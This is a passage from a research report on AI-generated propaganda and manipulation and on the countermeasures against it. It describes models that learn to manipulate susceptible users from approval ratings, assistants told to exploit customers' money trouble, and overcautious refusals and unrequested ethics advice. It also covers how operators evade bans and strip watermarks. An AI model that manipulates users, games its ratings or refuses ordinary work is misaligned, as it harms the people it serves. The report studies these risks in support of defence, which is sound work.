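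Brandt writes that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than any social media post could, but she gives no figures for how many people asked them about it. Most who asked had probably already seen the video or heard about it, so the chatbots may have confirmed the rumour more often than they introduced it. That could still do a good deal of harm, because they were trying to check whether the rumour was true.

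Refusing to answer would have prevented the error, and early chatbots refused more often. But NewsGuard argues, according to The Decoder, that this policy created "the illusion of safety but left users in the dark". A voter who asks a chatbot about a rumour and gets no answer has to go back to where she heard it.

### Planted text or missing coverage

Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident. The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin group of websites, looks more deliberate, because it seems to publish for models rather than people. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. According to investigations cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. TildeOpen's developers removed its sites from their training text because of the threat. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading AI tools had repeated the network's false claims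 in about a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

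In April 2025, testers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known falsehoods that the press had already debunked, and five closely followed very specific stories on the Pravda sites. Testers in each city put every question to every chatbot four times, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5%, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited the Pravda sites in 34 answers, only four of which used the site to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 presented it as one source among conflicting reports, which makes a propaganda site look like an ordinary newspaper.

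All 34 citations appeared in answers to the narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to the researchers' own. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to all kinds of questions, whereas a shortage of reliable coverage would affect only answers to obscure ones. They conclude that such shortages, known as data voids, explain the results better.

The network has probably not corrupted the models in general. Suppose its articles average 500 tokens and a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. Even if the developer collected all 3.6 million articles, they would make up only 0.018% of the training text, and less after the developer removed duplicates. But the network's articles could easily be the only text about an imaginary laboratory in Armenia.

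Planting text and exploiting a data void can therefore be the same thing. In 2026, Decode39 reports, eleven Pravda sites carried a false claim that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians a month dying as they tried to cross the river Tisza into Hungary. Journalists don't usually write about reports that don't exist, so the people who invented this one also created the void it filled. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their test also provides little evidence about training data, since chatbots that cite web pages may have found them through search. The test's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, so they are weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions would be.

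### The latest audit

The most recent large test had fairly reassuring results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one asking whether the event had happened and a leading one assuming it had. In mid-July they asked the six chatbots that Americans use most, all of which could search the web, all 30 questions. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it got the point right at the start, assessed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the correct conclusion.

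On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR also compared the AI tools with traditional search, counting a page of search results as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. AI summaries above search results failed more often, and those in Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

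Many of the weaker answers mixed good and bad information. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta's chatbot attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot warned in the sixth paragraph that no government had confirmed the story.

Timing probably explains the difference between this result and the Talarico case. NewsGuard had already written a fact check of every story in the audit, and some of the stories were months old, so the chatbots' searches had more chance of finding a reliable account. Google's and Microsoft's tools could draw on less than a day's coverage of the Talarico video. Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, has also found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and good ones are scarce. An audit of older falsehoods therefore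 tends to make chatbots look safer than they are on the day a falsehood appears.

Google objected that questions like NPR's are rare, and Alyukov and colleagues also think few people would see such errors in normal use. But even a small share of users can be many people. If one in 10,000 (an invented figure) of OpenAI's weekly users asked about a planted story each week, and a quarter of them got an answer that did not properly correct it, that would be 30,000 people a week. They would be asking about many different stories, though, so no single campaign would reach all of them.

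### Instructions from the owner

A chatbot's owner can make it slant its answers without planting anything on the web. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began to answer questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless claim that white South Africans are victims of an organised extermination. xAI said the next day that an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic, in breach of the company's rules. It did not name the person who made the change. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

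Outsiders can't check xAI's account of who changed the prompt or why, but the account confirms that one person could alter a whole service's replies. Users noticed within hours because Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked about it. An instruction to slant only the answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. In *Generative AI as a Disinformation Tool*, Dikaiakos (2025) worries about this kind of steering, in which a provider's business interests shape answers that still look neutral. His essay does not measure how often this happens.

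In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how readily 15 models would steer customers when instructed to. The models acted as customer service assistants for invented companies, in 540 everyday decisions with two options each. The researchers first recorded which option a model recommended without instructions, then told it in the system prompt to get the customer to choose the other one. In one case, an airline passenger who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's lack of money as the reason.

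The nine open-weight models steered customers towards the company's option in 54% of replies, compared with 14% when they had no instruction. Google's models did so in 87% to 91% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception. It did so in at most about 2% of replies, which suggests that developers can train a model not to comply.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the assistants took advantage of what customers revealed about themselves. Each message had two versions that differed by one sentence, which might say, for example, that money was tight or that it was not an issue. The instruction to sell made the open-weight models use the customer's situation against them more often when money was tight (by 10.4 percentage points) and when the customer was anxious (by 6.7 points). Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were affected no more than others, and those who said they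 did not understand the subject were affected slightly less.

This is closer to targeting individuals than anything in the published influence operations. The assistant needs no profile because the customer volunteers the information. But the experiment did not test whether models exploit vanity or greed. It also had no real customers, so it doesn't show that anyone would have taken the voucher.

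Judging by the earlier experiments on sponsored books and basic income, owners can steer purchases more easily than political opinions.

### How training on approval can single out users

A model can also become manipulative without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on people's ratings, and users are an obvious source of cheap ratings. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

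In an invented example, 98% of users rate honest advice 7 out of 10 and flattery 3, while the other 2% rate honest advice 6 and flattery 9.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 6 = 6.98 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 9 = 3.12 |
| Flatters only the susceptible 2% | 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04 |

Training on these ratings strongly discourages general flattery, which most people dislike. But it slightly favours a model that flatters only the people who enjoy it, if the model can identify them from the conversation. The developer sees a small rise in the average rating and has no obvious reason to worry. Reading a sample of conversations may not help much either, since a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of including no susceptible users.

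Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by continuing safety training and by having other models filter the training conversations. These measures sometimes worked but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The main limitation is that the users were simulated, and their weaknesses may have been easier to detect than real people's. But there is some evidence from a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

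This gives the dependence view its strongest link to dark traits. Unlike a campaigner, a model trained on approval would only have to respond to signs that a user likes being told he is brilliant. Nobody has tested whether training on real users' ratings has this effect on people high in narcissism, so this is only a plausible risk.

### One shared error or ten separate ones

Homogenisation can be dangerous even if the dominant model is no less accurate than its rivals. Suppose a million people in each of two countries ask the same question, and each model independently has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. In the first country, 70% of people use one model and the rest are split equally among nine small ones. In the second, ten models each answer 10% of people. On average, 20,000 people per question get a wrong answer in each country.

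The mistakes are distributed very differently. In the first country, at least 700,000 people are misled whenever the dominant model is wrong, which happens on one question in 50. In the second, misleading that many people would require at least seven of the ten models to be wrong at once. There are 120 ways to choose seven models out of ten, so the chance is about 120 × 0.02⁷ × 0.98³, or one in seven billion. Far more often, on about one question in six, exactly one model is wrong and misleads its 100,000 users. If one of them compares answers with a friend who uses another model, they will notice the disagreement. In the first country, the friend probably uses the dominant model too and gets the same wrong answer.

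But models are not really independent, because their developers train them on much of the same web text and their search tools can find the same false page. Google's and Microsoft's tools both repeated the accusation against Talarico. Suppose that half of each model's errors come from sources that mislead all the models.

| | One model with 70% of questions | Ten equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of people misled | 2% | 2% |
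| Chance that at least 70% are misled, if errors are independent | 2% | About one in seven billion |
| Chance that at least 70% are misled, if half of all errors are shared | 2% | About 1% |

If models share sources, going from one dominant model to ten equal ones only halves the risk of a mistake that misleads most people. Competition between chatbots therefore protects well against a rogue system prompt, which affects one company's product, but much less well against a data void, which can affect all of them. Most such mistakes would be harmless, like the wrong date for a bridge, and people would have time to correct many of the rest, but they would have very little time to correct a false claim about a candidate on the day before an election.

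## What AI developers can do

Developers can control much of what their own chatbots tell people, but much less of what propagandists write with them. They can train a model to refuse requests, test it for manipulation, ban users and mark the model's output so that software can recognise it. Most of these measures work only on models that developers run themselves, and a propagandist can usually find another model.

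### Where a developer can interrupt a campaign

Goldstein and colleagues group possible countermeasures by the four things a propagandist needs: a model that writes realistic text, access to that model, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that believes it. Developers have the most control over the first two.

Goldstein and colleagues judge each measure by whether it is technically possible, whether those who must adopt it are likely to do so, what harm it might do and how much it would help. Few measures do well on all four. Finding and deleting all AI-written text on the internet would solve the problem, but nobody could do it. Warning people about AI-written text is easy but much less effective.

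The surest measure at the building stage is not to build large models, but Goldstein and colleagues already considered that extremely unlikely in 2023. Developers can also train models to be more factual. This should help against some falsehoods, since Costello and colleagues found that a model told to use only accurate information was much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But Goldstein and colleagues point out that most successful influence operations build on something true, and that a model that rarely produced falsehoods might be more persuasive when used by propagandists. Even a perfectly accurate model could deceive readers about who is speaking, for example by writing fifty truthful objections to a cycle lane under invented names.

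A developer can control access by making users state their purpose, accepting only trusted institutions or limiting how much each user generates. OpenAI once required people who wanted to build on its models to state their intended use, but later switched to a faster, more automated sign-up. Checking applications by hand is slow and drives away paying customers. A limit on output would mostly hinder operators who post comments in bulk, and they seldom reach anyone. Operators who place a few good articles with real news outlets have reached larger audiences, and a limit would hardly affect them.

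### Why disinformation is hard to refuse

A model can recognise a request for help forging a banknote as harmful more easily than a request for disinformation, because most of the writing in a disinformation campaign looks ordinary, such as short biographies for social media accounts, complaints about the council and replies agreeing with them. The harm comes from what the sender knows and hides, which the model usually can't tell from the request. Novelists, satirists and people who train fact-checkers also have good reasons to ask for false stories.

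In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) sent 2,200 requests to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. The requests were for parts of an invented British campaign that spread false information about voting and made-up stories about members of Parliament. Only three models refused more than 10% of the requests on either theme, even though the researchers did not try to get around refusals. They acknowledge that much of the material they requested could seem harmless at face value.

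The refusals were also uneven. Two of the three models, Llama 2 and Gemma, refused some ordinary questions about the election. All three refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one, and they protected female Labour politicians the most and male Conservatives the least. A dominant model with this fault would give one party's supporters more help with their writing than the other's, even if its developer did not intend it to.

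### How often models comply

Older models were, on average, slightly more likely to write disinformation when asked to aim it at a particular reader. *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.6 million texts that eight models wrote in four languages, based on 324 false stories. Most requests included one of 150 reader profiles, which combined a country, a generation and a political leaning. The models wrote the text without any warning in 78% of cases when the request had no profile and 82% when it had one. The increase was ten percentage points for Google's Gemma and less than one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Meta's Llama became slightly less compliant.

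None of these profiles mentioned personality, so the figures don't show how often models would write dark-trait appeals. Models may also have little reason to refuse such requests. For example, an advert that promises vain readers an impressive bicycle contains nothing false, and a shop might reasonably want one.

The models of 2026 differ from one another much more. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 of them with claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources, and new claims are added every week. It includes claims that would do serious harm if people believed them, and excludes any that a fact check has found to be true. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse in 9% of its replies, compared with 91% for Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral. A model's size did not explain its score.

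A low score might mean that a model recognises propaganda, or only that it avoids politics. To tell which, Quelle and colleagues also asked the models to write posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented claims critical of China. The table shows how often some of the models complied.

| Model | Propaganda claims | Uncontroversial facts | Factual claims critical of China |
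|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Some of Haiku's resistance is general caution. It tended to add unwanted advice about journalism ethics to harmless posts, which the researchers' software counted as watering them down. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post, but in 35% of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. The Ministral models made the claims worse in more than 60% of their replies by adding invented details. Kimi and DeepSeek, the two Chinese models in the table, mostly resisted true statements about China. This is censorship and doesn't protect anyone from disinformation.

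Strictness makes a model much less useful to ordinary users. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests for political posts contain state propaganda (an invented figure) and the rest are harmless. At the rates in the table, Haiku would refuse or weaken 91 of the propaganda posts and 2,970 of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse or weaken 56 and 495, respectively. Haiku would therefore catch 35 more propaganda posts but also refuse or weaken about 2,500 more harmless ones. A developer could reasonably decide that the extra caution isn't worth it.

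Models may also be worse at resisting claims that are new to them. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested ten models by asking them to write posts supporting 540 fabricated claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 2.4% of the time, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.6%, and the other eight never refused. These figures count only outright refusals, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. But they suggest that models are much better at recognizing familiar propaganda than newly invented claims, which operators can always produce.

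Occasional refusals add almost nothing to an operator's costs. In the earlier formula for the cost of writing with a model, a refusal counts as one more unusable draft, but software can discard it without anyone reading it. If a model refuses nine times out of ten at random, the operator can ask ten times. Refusals stop a campaign only if the model consistently refuses to write a message, however the request is worded, and the operator has no access to a more compliant model.

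### Testing whether a model manipulates its users

Refusals mostly concern text that a user wants to send to other people. A developer also needs to know whether its model manipulates the user. Researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish two harms of manipulation. It undermines people's ability to reason, which is bad even if the attempt fails, and it may also lead them to act against their interests.

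*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both harms in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side. For some participants, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while for others it had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a chatbot.

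When the model was told to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one of eight such tactics, which included appeals to guilt and false urgency. Without that instruction, 8.8% still did. People who encountered more manipulation were often no more likely to change their minds, sign a petition or give up part of their bonus payment, so the frequency of these tactics is a poor guide to their effect.

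Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while vilifying other people was associated with more. These exploratory correlations don't show what effect each tactic had, partly because the model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

The model's influence also depended on the subject and the country. It was strongest on investments and weakest on health, where people found the chatbot repetitive. Indian participants responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested its model only on British voters would learn little about how it affects Indian investors, but testing every important use in every large market would be expensive.

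The measure of success has a weakness too, because it counts any change of mind, including one that results from a fair argument. Akbulut and colleagues also tested only a model's influence on its own user, not how useful the model would be to someone writing propaganda for others.

Businesses other than the developer run many assistants and can give them hidden sales targets. When Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models such targets, 14 pursued them, and 12 of those used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The researchers also tried to detect this from the conversation alone, as an outside auditor would have to. Software they trained for this identified replies that exploited a customer's situation with 79% accuracy. General-purpose models asked to judge the replies averaged 62% at best, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the test replies were exploitative. If fewer than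 about a fifth of real replies were exploitative, most alarms from software with 79% accuracy would probably be false.

Detection got worse when customers revealed a kind of vulnerability that was missing from the training examples. The examples covered distress, money trouble, ignorance and having nobody to ask, but not dark traits, so an auditor's software might easily miss an assistant that sold things by flattering vain customers. When businesses told their assistants to hide the sales target, the software was also little better than chance at telling whether a business was behind the push. Training on more varied instructions helped a good deal.

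A developer that hosts the model is better placed than an auditor because it can read the business's instructions and train the model not to follow them.

### How models answer users who voice dark traits

A model could also make dark traits worse by approving of them. Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, wrote 192 messages in which someone describes narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic behaviour and asks for reassurance. The behaviour ranged from morally grey to seriously wrong. They sent them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Next. About 90% of the replies challenged the behaviour, 5% were mixed, 4% encouraged it and fewer than 1% were refusals.

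Most of the encouragement came from the open-weight models in the mildest cases. Qwen challenged all of the most serious messages but encouraged the user in 23% of the mildest. In one of these, the user tells his parents about his brother's financial risks and his sister's impulsive spending, and thinks it's natural that they trust his judgment more. Llama and Qwen both praised his maturity. Claude listed "red flags" in his account, and GPT-5 described honesty as natural but suggested fairer ways to go about it.

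The researchers counted both Claude's and GPT-5's replies as corrective, although GPT-5 began by agreeing with the user. It's also debatable whether the user did anything wrong, since his parents had asked and he says he told the truth. A model that treats every such message as a sign of manipulation would insult many people who are only describing a careless sibling.

The results are still fairly reassuring about how models respond to open boasting and scheming. They are weaker evidence about the risk that a model trained on users' approval will learn to pick out the few people who enjoy flattery, because each test message described the behaviour outright and got a single reply. Someone who likes being told he is brilliant may reveal it gradually over months of talk about his work. The study also did not follow real users to see whether being challenged changed how they behaved.

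### Monitoring and bans

The company running the model can see the requests behind posts, whereas a social media platform sees only the finished posts and the accounts that share them. If the property developer asks a chatbot for objections from fifty invented residents, the company has all fifty in one conversation, while the neighbourhood forum receives them from fifty accounts over several weeks. The company can also read instructions that readers don't see, such as an order to remove the name of a state news agency from a story.

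Anthropic says it is upstream of the platforms, so it can sometimes stop an operation before it has an audience. It reports that operators increasingly keep their instructions in files that the model reads in each session, and that some reused these almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. This saves them work but makes separate sessions easier to connect. After a ban, Anthropic builds software to detect the same patterns of behaviour and passes details such as website addresses and account names to other companies. Sharing these details matters because a ban stops the writing but leaves the websites and fake accounts in place.

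Banned users often come back. Operators got round Anthropic's controls by rotating accounts and using foreign phone numbers and services that hid their location. In a cybercrime case from the same report, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks, so the activity would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic's monitoring also failed to catch at least one important operation at first, and the company found the Russian-speaking operator behind the radio station in Bangui only after a tip from outside investigators.

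Monitoring reduces other users' privacy, because a company can't look for propagandists without scanning other people's conversations too. The records that help it catch propagandists would also help it profile its users.

If an operator moves to another company's service, the first company can no longer monitor him, though the second may notice him if the two share information. If he moves to an open-weight model on his own computer, no developer has any record of what he asks for. He may not give up much by using an open-weight model. The Ministral models, which were the most compliant in the July 2026 tests, are open-weight, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training can make even a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model from 2024. Lacking the best models would probably be a greater disadvantage when building software, such as the Malaysian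 targeting platform, than when writing posts.

Bans therefore work best against operators who are careless or value convenience. Such operators seem to be common, judging by the Iranian operators who disguised their location but then told Claude which state institutions they worked for.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to generated text so that software can recognise it later. In one well-known method, software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest before the model chooses each token. The split looks random. The software then slightly raises the odds of the favoured tokens. After "I cycled to", for example, the favoured part might include "work" but not "the". Readers don't notice the change, because a sentence can usually continue in several good ways.

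To check a text, someone with the key recreates the split for each token and counts how many of the tokens are favoured. A person writing without the model will use favoured tokens only as often as chance would produce. If the text has T tokens, g of them are favoured, and the favoured part is a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of favoured tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is favoured. Unmarked text of that length would have about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If this text has 140, its score is 40 divided by 7.07, or about 5.7. About one in 130 million unmarked texts would score that high.

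Short texts are much harder to identify. In each row of the table, 70% of the tokens are favoured.

| Tokens in the text | Favoured tokens | Score (z) | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 2.2 | 1 in 47 |
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |

If a forum flagged every 30-token post with 21 or more favoured tokens, it would wrongly flag about 21,000 of every million human-written posts of that length. Unreliable detection of short posts helps propagandists, who often write them.

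Goldstein and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace individual posts to a model, but thought it might be possible with larger collections of text. The formula shows why. Fifty objections to the cycle lane, at 30 tokens each, make 1,500 tokens. Even if the watermark is so weak that only 55% of the tokens are favoured, the combined score is 75 divided by 19.4, or about 3.9. But someone has to suspect that the fifty posts belong together before testing them as one text.

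Rewording a text, translating it or mixing it with human writing weakens its watermark. Text with little freedom of wording, such as a quotation or a list of ingredients, can hardly carry a watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the software that adds one. Goldstein and colleagues warn that a pattern strong enough to identify single posts might be strong enough for operators to find and remove. If only some developers use watermarks, propagandists can choose a model from a developer that doesn't, and a legal duty to mark AI text would bind only developers within the law's jurisdiction.

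Another idea is to train models on data with subtle alterations that show up in the models' output. Researchers at Meta have done this with images, altering as little as 1% of the training data. Goldstein and colleagues thought it might not work for text, which has less room to hide a pattern.

Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model had produced the text, not whether the text was false or the sender was hiding their identity. Many people use chatbots to edit honest writing, and a forum that deleted all watermarked posts would remove their posts along with those from fake personas.

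### What company safety frameworks cover

Leading developers publish frameworks listing the dangers they will track as their models improve. They commit to measuring each listed danger and to adding safeguards as it grows. OpenAI's first version, from late 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, reduced these to three and dropped persuasion.

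OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now counts a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. A commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the company removed persuasion even from its secondary list of research categories.

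OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its list of catastrophic dangers is defensible. Persuasion is measurable, but the published evidence doesn't show that it is as severe a danger as a biological weapon. Most covert campaigns reach few people, and eight weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot barely changed anyone's politics. The case for removing it is weaker for a service with more than a billion users, because even a small effect on what people buy or believe could add up.

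Although OpenAI dropped persuasion from this framework, it still investigates and bans influence operations. Akbulut and colleagues also list OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour among the documents that refer to manipulation or related ideas. But a rule about behaviour is a weaker commitment than a promise to measure the danger and add safeguards as it grows.

Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, published under its Frontier Safety Framework, includes early results from experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on whether the model manipulates its users. Anthropic's misuse team looks for seven kinds of harm, including influence operations, fraud and surveillance. Such monitoring can catch customers who use a model to deceive other people, but a developer needs tests like DeepMind's to find out whether the model manipulates the customers themselves.

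## What platforms and lawmakers can do

Developers usually can't see where a text goes after their model generates it. Platforms can see which accounts post it and when, and lawmakers can limit how campaigners use personal data to choose their readers. Both can achieve more by examining behaviour and data than by examining wording, since a model can reword anything. Several governments now require labels on AI text, but the labels seem to do little to make it less persuasive.

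### Accounts that act together

A platform that searches for identical posts will miss fifty objections to a cycle lane if a language model has worded each one differently. But one person running fifty accounts leaves other traces. The person may create the accounts in the same week, use the same internet connection for all of them, or have them share a link within minutes of one another. Software can look for these patterns without analyzing the text of the posts.

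Suppose two unrelated residents each post once a day, at a random moment in a 16-hour day. They have about a 0.2% chance of posting within a minute of each other on any given day, and about one chance in 190 million of doing so on five or more days in a month. A forum with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs, so a rule that flagged every pair with five or more such days in a month would produce a false match only about once every four months.

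Real residents' posts can also cluster in time. Many will post just after a council meeting ends, and a cycling club may ask all its members to write in that evening. Organised campaigning is lawful, and a platform that treats it as fraud will silence people who have done nothing wrong. The developer's campaign is different because its fifty residents are invented. Before it removes anything, a platform can ask the holders of suspicious accounts to show that they are different people. Patient operators are harder to catch, because they can vary the timing of their posts as well as the wording.

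Platforms also have to act on the patterns they can detect. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) examines how they handled the campaign before Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026. Over 50 days, a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures") ran 121 political adverts for five AI-generated videos, although Meta had already banned political adverts in the EU. Meta classified all 121 as political and removed individual adverts, but the page kept publishing the same content under new advert numbers. In 96% of cases, the new advert appeared on the day the previous one ended or the day after. At one point, 17 adverts for the same video were running at once.

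Meta's public archive doesn't distinguish adverts the company removed from those that expired, so some of these relaunches may have been ordinary renewals. Still, outsiders found the pattern in Meta's data, and Meta could have found it too. Meta had the best record of the three platforms Alliance4Europe examined, responding in under a day on average. Google removed none of the 15 adverts researchers reported. When TikTok received a report about 105 accounts that seemed to be working together, it replied that it had found no violations. It may have been right, but it gave no explanation that would let anyone check.

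### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could make fake crowds harder to create by asking for proof that a person is behind each account. The simplest proof is an identity document, but that would let the platform, or a government that demanded its records, connect every post to a name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative in *Personhood credentials*. A trusted issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single digital credential. Cryptography then lets the holder prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The website can limit each holder to one account, and neither the website nor the issuer can trace the holder's activity from site to site.

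The developer would then need fifty people to open fifty accounts. If he paid each of them $5 (an invented price) to lend him their credentials, his campaign would cost $250, which probably wouldn't stop him. At the same price, a swarm of 100,000 accounts would cost $500,000. Proof of personhood is therefore a better defence against huge swarms than against small local frauds. It also doesn't stop a real person from posting a model's text under his own name.

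Critics worry that whistleblowers and dissidents may not trust an issuer's promise that nobody can trace them, and that people without documents may be unable to get a credential. China already requires users to register with their real names, which shows how a government can use such checks to find its critics. A platform could reduce the harm by making credentials optional and accepting several issuers, including some outside government. But if it then showed posts by verified people to more readers, everyone else would be under pressure to verify.

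### Labels on AI text

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels make people resist AI-written arguments. The researchers had GPT-4o write a message supporting each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected any factual errors. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw a label naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

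On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, and plausibly no more than about two points either way, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. Nearly everyone believed the label, so the small difference wasn't because people overlooked or doubted it. The label also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. However, older people responded about three points less to messages with an AI label than to those with a human one.

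The experiment doesn't establish how a label would affect propaganda, because the messages were accurate, few people had firm views on the policies, and "expert AI model" is a more flattering description than any law requires. But the result is consistent with the finding by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot is just as persuasive when it identifies itself as one.

Labels seem to affect what people think of the source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which some people learned that the advice they received came from an AI. They rated its source as less competent, but they thought no less of the advice and were just as willing to use it. In another experiment, people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. As with trait matching, judgments of persuasiveness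 do not reliably show whether anyone's opinion changed.

Compulsory labels also burden honest writers. Someone who used a chatbot to tidy up a truthful complaint might lose some credibility with readers, while a propagandist would leave the label off. Supporters can reply that labels don't remove anything from public view, and that readers may want to know how a text was produced even if it doesn't change their minds. These are reasonable arguments for openness, but they don't show that labels protect readers from manipulation.

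### Fact-checks and community notes

A fact-check addresses the claim, so it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. Meta ended its programme of paying outside fact-checkers in the US in 2025 and replaced it with community notes, which X already used. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Users now write the notes and rate one another's. The software publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so a group of like-minded users can't publish a note by voting for it together.

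In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note on X reduced a post's subsequent reposts by about 46%, but its total reposts by less than 12%. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note appeared. The fake video about James Talarico spread so fast that even an excellent note the next morning would have missed most of its audience.

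Community Notes on X require agreement between people who usually disagree, which takes time and may never happen on the most divisive subjects. Since 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes that people then rate, which could speed up the writing but not the agreement. Professional fact-checkers don't need that agreement, but there are few of them and many users distrust them. Neither approach raises a serious free-expression problem if it only adds information, but hiding posts that a platform's checkers have marked as false does, because some of those judgments will be wrong.

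### The EU's limits on political targeting

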